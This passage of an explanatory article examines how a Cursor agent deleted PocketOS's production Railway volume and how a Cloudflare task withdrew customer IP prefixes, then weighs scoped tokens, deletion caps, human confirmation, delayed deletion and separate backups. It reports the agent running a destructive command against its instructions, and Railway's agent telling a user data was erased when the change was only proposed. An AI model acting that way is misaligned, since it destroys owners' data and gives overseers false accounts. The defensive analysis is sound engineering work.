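Crane's post, written about 30 hours after the deletion, reports that Railway's backups of the volume had gone too. Railway's documentation did warn of this: ["Wiping a volume deletes all backups,"](Railway) 

according to its list of known limitations. The newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. The company restored it, and on Saturday morning rental companies had customers arriving whose bookings were missing. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild the records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

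Railway later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's 27 April announcement of the recovery, and *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that both companies confirmed it. Accounts based only on Crane's first post therefore describe the loss as permanent, although it lasted about three days.

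Abdelwahab says the deletion also applied to the volume's backups, which made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard. Railway keeps separate copies at another site in case of disaster, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy Railway used.

Another customer who made the same call 11 days earlier had less luck. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) describes deleting the volume with the production data while trying to repair a database that had two volumes attached in the same place. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and didn't mention any disaster copies. It isn't clear why the answers differed, though the millions of views on Crane's post may have helped, and an owner can't count on that much attention.

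### Valid commands with too wide a reach

| | Cloudflare | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the command | Scheduled clean-up task | Cursor agent |
| Intended target | Prefixes awaiting deletion | A volume used for testing |
| Actual target | All 4,306 BYOIP prefixes | The production volume |
| Removed | About 1,100 in 50 minutes | 1 in 9 seconds |

In both cases the command was valid and the sender had permission, so the receiving system carried it out. Neither system limited the number or value of the things the sender could delete.

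The main difference is that Cloudflare had time to test. Its code existed for 15 days before it ran, and a test with realistic data could have exposed the fault. An agent may compose a command seconds before sending it, which leaves nobody time to test it, so the limits have to be in place before anyone knows what the agent will try.

Crane's agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them, and it ran one anyway. Crane concludes that such instructions are only advice, and that the services receiving the commands have to enforce the limits. This seems right, and enforced limits would have helped antjanlaban too.

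### Credentials that cover only the task

A token limited to the staging environment would have stopped the agent, because Railway would have refused its request to delete a production volume. But PocketOS needed the token for domain names, which customers normally use to reach the live service. A project token for production might have worked for domains but would apparently still have allowed the deletion, so PocketOS needed a token that could only change domains.

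Until a service offers such tokens, it is safest to keep broad ones away from agents. Railway advises treating even a workspace token as administrator access. It also offers agents a separate connection with a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens that don't stay on the user's disk. Abdelwahab claims that an agent can't "go rogue" through this connection. Even if that is true, an agent that can run shell commands can still find an old token and call the ordinary API, so the owner has to revoke the old tokens as well.

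Narrow credentials would have done little to limit what Cloudflare's clean-up task could delete. Any BYOIP customer might ask to remove a prefix, so the task needed permission to delete any customer's prefixes.

### A cap that stops 1,100 deletions and passes three

API rate limits can't replace a cap on deletions. Railway limits Pro plan customers to 10,000 requests an hour, mainly to protect its API from overload. Cloudflare's task deleted about 1,320 prefixes an hour, so a limit like Railway's wouldn't have stopped it.

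Suppose instead that Cloudflare lets the task delete at most 1% of its BYOIP prefixes a day. With 4,306 prefixes, the cap is 43:

| Prefixes to delete | Share of all prefixes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.07% | Deletes them |
| 1,100 | 25.5% | Stops and alerts an engineer |

If the program counts the list before it starts, it finds 4,306 entries, which is over the cap, and deletes nothing. If it sends a separate request for each prefix and the server checks only the size of each request, every request passes because it removes only one prefix. The server therefore needs to keep a running total of deletions. At the pace of 20 February, that total would have reached the cap after about two minutes, with 43 prefixes already deleted.

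The task should also stay stopped until a person has looked at the list. If it resumed the next day, it would delete everything in about 100 days. Only a person should be able to raise the cap.

Suppose that on another day the list has three prefixes. Two are unused, but the third carries 20% of all BYOIP traffic and is on the list by mistake. The cap would still allow the command to delete all three, because it limits only the number of prefixes, regardless of what depends on them. A second limit on how much traffic the deletion can affect, such as 1%, would catch this case.

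Neither limit would have reliably protected PocketOS. The agent deleted one volume, and a cap on the number of deletions must allow at least one if it allows any. If the company had only four volumes, a percentage cap might have blocked the deletion because one volume would be 25% of the total, but it would have blocked every other volume deletion too. Traffic is also a poor guide to the value of stored data, as it is with Terraform plans.

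A better rule for volumes that contain data is to require a person to confirm every deletion. Crane suggests having the owner type the volume's name or approve the request by text message or email. Typing the name is weak protection because an agent can type it too. A message to the owner's phone works better, as long as the agent can't access it.

After the February outage, Cloudflare planned a circuit breaker, a program that halts changes when they happen too fast or affect too much. It also planned to trigger the breaker when customers' services showed signs of trouble. This trigger could catch the mistaken deletion of one customer's busy prefix, but only after that customer's service had begun to fail.

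### Gradual rollout and Code Orange

The clean-up task was part of a reliability programme that Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) sets out. Cloudflare began the programme after two outages. On 18 November 2025 its network had serious failures for about two hours and ten minutes, and on 5 December it stopped serving 28% of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes. Both outages began with a configuration change that Cloudflare sent to its data centres around the world at once. Quicksilver, the system that distributes such changes, could reach 90% of Cloudflare's servers within seconds.

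Cloudflare was already more careful with new software. The team responsible for a service defines what counts as a healthy release, how quickly to roll it out and what to do if it fails. The release goes to Cloudflare's employees first, then to growing shares of customers, starting with those on free plans. If the measurements get worse at any step, the system automatically restores the old version.

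Code Orange extended this method to configuration. Cloudflare has since finished the programme and built Snapstone, a system that packages a configuration change, releases it in steps and reverses it automatically if something goes wrong. Most of Cloudflare's internal configuration changes no longer reach the whole network instantly.

Cloudflare also runs separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. In its Workers system, which runs customers' programs, a bad change should now affect only a small share of free customers before the system reverses it. Cloudflare started the stepwise process for Workers more than 50 times in one week, which suggests that it doesn't have to slow engineers down much.

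Other parts of the programme deal with failures that still get through. A service that receives configuration it can't read keeps using the last version that worked, where possible. Cloudflare set up backup access for staff to 18 important services during an outage, and more than 200 people took part in a drill on 7 April 2026. It also wrote a set of mandatory engineering rules, called the Codex (no relation to OpenAI's agent), and has AI reviewers check code against them. One rule requires a service to confirm that the systems it relies on are in an expected state before it acts. A clean-up task that followed this rule might have stopped when every prefix appeared on its list.

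Cloudflare says the finished work would have prevented the November and December outages. It doesn't say the same about the February outage. It also doesn't mention the circuit breaker for large withdrawals in its announcement, so it is unclear whether Cloudflare has built it.

Gradual rollout could have helped in February if the steps had suited the task. Starting with Cloudflare's own addresses would have been better than starting with free customers, since probably few of them bring their own address ranges. The company began investigating 17 minutes after the task started, because of errors on its 1.1.1.1 website. If the task had begun with Cloudflare's addresses and then paused for half an hour, engineers might have stopped it before it reached any customers.

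PocketOS could not have benefited, because nobody can delete 1% of a single volume and wait to see what happens.

### Delayed deletion

With delayed deletion, also called soft deletion, a service marks something as deleted but keeps the data for a set period. Railway's dashboard already waited 48 hours before erasing a volume, but the API erased it at once. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* warned that the deletion was permanent, but an agent that called the API without reading the documentation would not have seen the warning.

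Within a week of the PocketOS deletion, Railway applied the same 48-hour delay to volume deletions made through the API (*Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle*, 2026). It also began delaying the deletion of a volume's backups. Delaying deletion is probably the most useful of Railway's changes, because it works even when the token grants too much access and the agent is wrong about the target.

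Cloudflare's outage is some evidence that reversible deletion speeds recovery. Where the task had left the bindings in place, customers could re-enable their own prefixes, and most of those prefixes returned more than two and a half hours before the last of the others. If the task had only marked the bindings as deleted, the rest might have come back as quickly.

The delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but the deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, and a company that noticed it on Monday morning would have been too late. A week-long delay would be safer for production data, but it would mean storing unwanted data for longer.

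The delay also has to cover every way of destroying the data. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) reports losing a database by replacing its volume on 7 May, after the API change. According to the reply on Railway's forum, the 48-hour delay applies to deleting a volume, not to wiping it. The owner also needs a way to cancel a pending deletion. Railway (2026) added one for storage buckets to its dashboard in August.

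Railway's own agent holds changes for review before they take effect, which prevents the deletion instead of reversing it. *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026) reports that this agent erased a database. Railway's support bot replied that the screenshots showed the removal as "Discarded", so it had never happened. The safeguard apparently worked, but the agent had told the user that the data was gone. An agent should make clear when a change it reports is only proposed.

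### Backups that the same command can't delete

Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* describes three kinds of protection for a database. Scheduled copies of the volume help when a bad update damages some rows. A continuous record of changes lets the owner restore the database to a chosen minute. If someone deletes the volume or the whole project, the guide advises relying only on a separate export of the data.

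The guide suggests making this export every night and storing it in another Railway bucket or with a different provider. A different provider is safer, because an account token like the one at PocketOS could presumably delete a Railway bucket too. The program that uploads the exports should be able to add files but not remove them, so that an agent that finds its credentials can't use them to delete the backups.

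Railway also recommends restoring an export into a spare database from time to time and recording how long this takes and how old the data is. The main problem for PocketOS was that its copy was three months old. A nightly export made at 3 a.m. would have been less than a day old on Friday afternoon. At Railway's price of $0.015 per gigabyte a month, keeping 30 of these exports at 10 GB each would cost about $4.50 a month.
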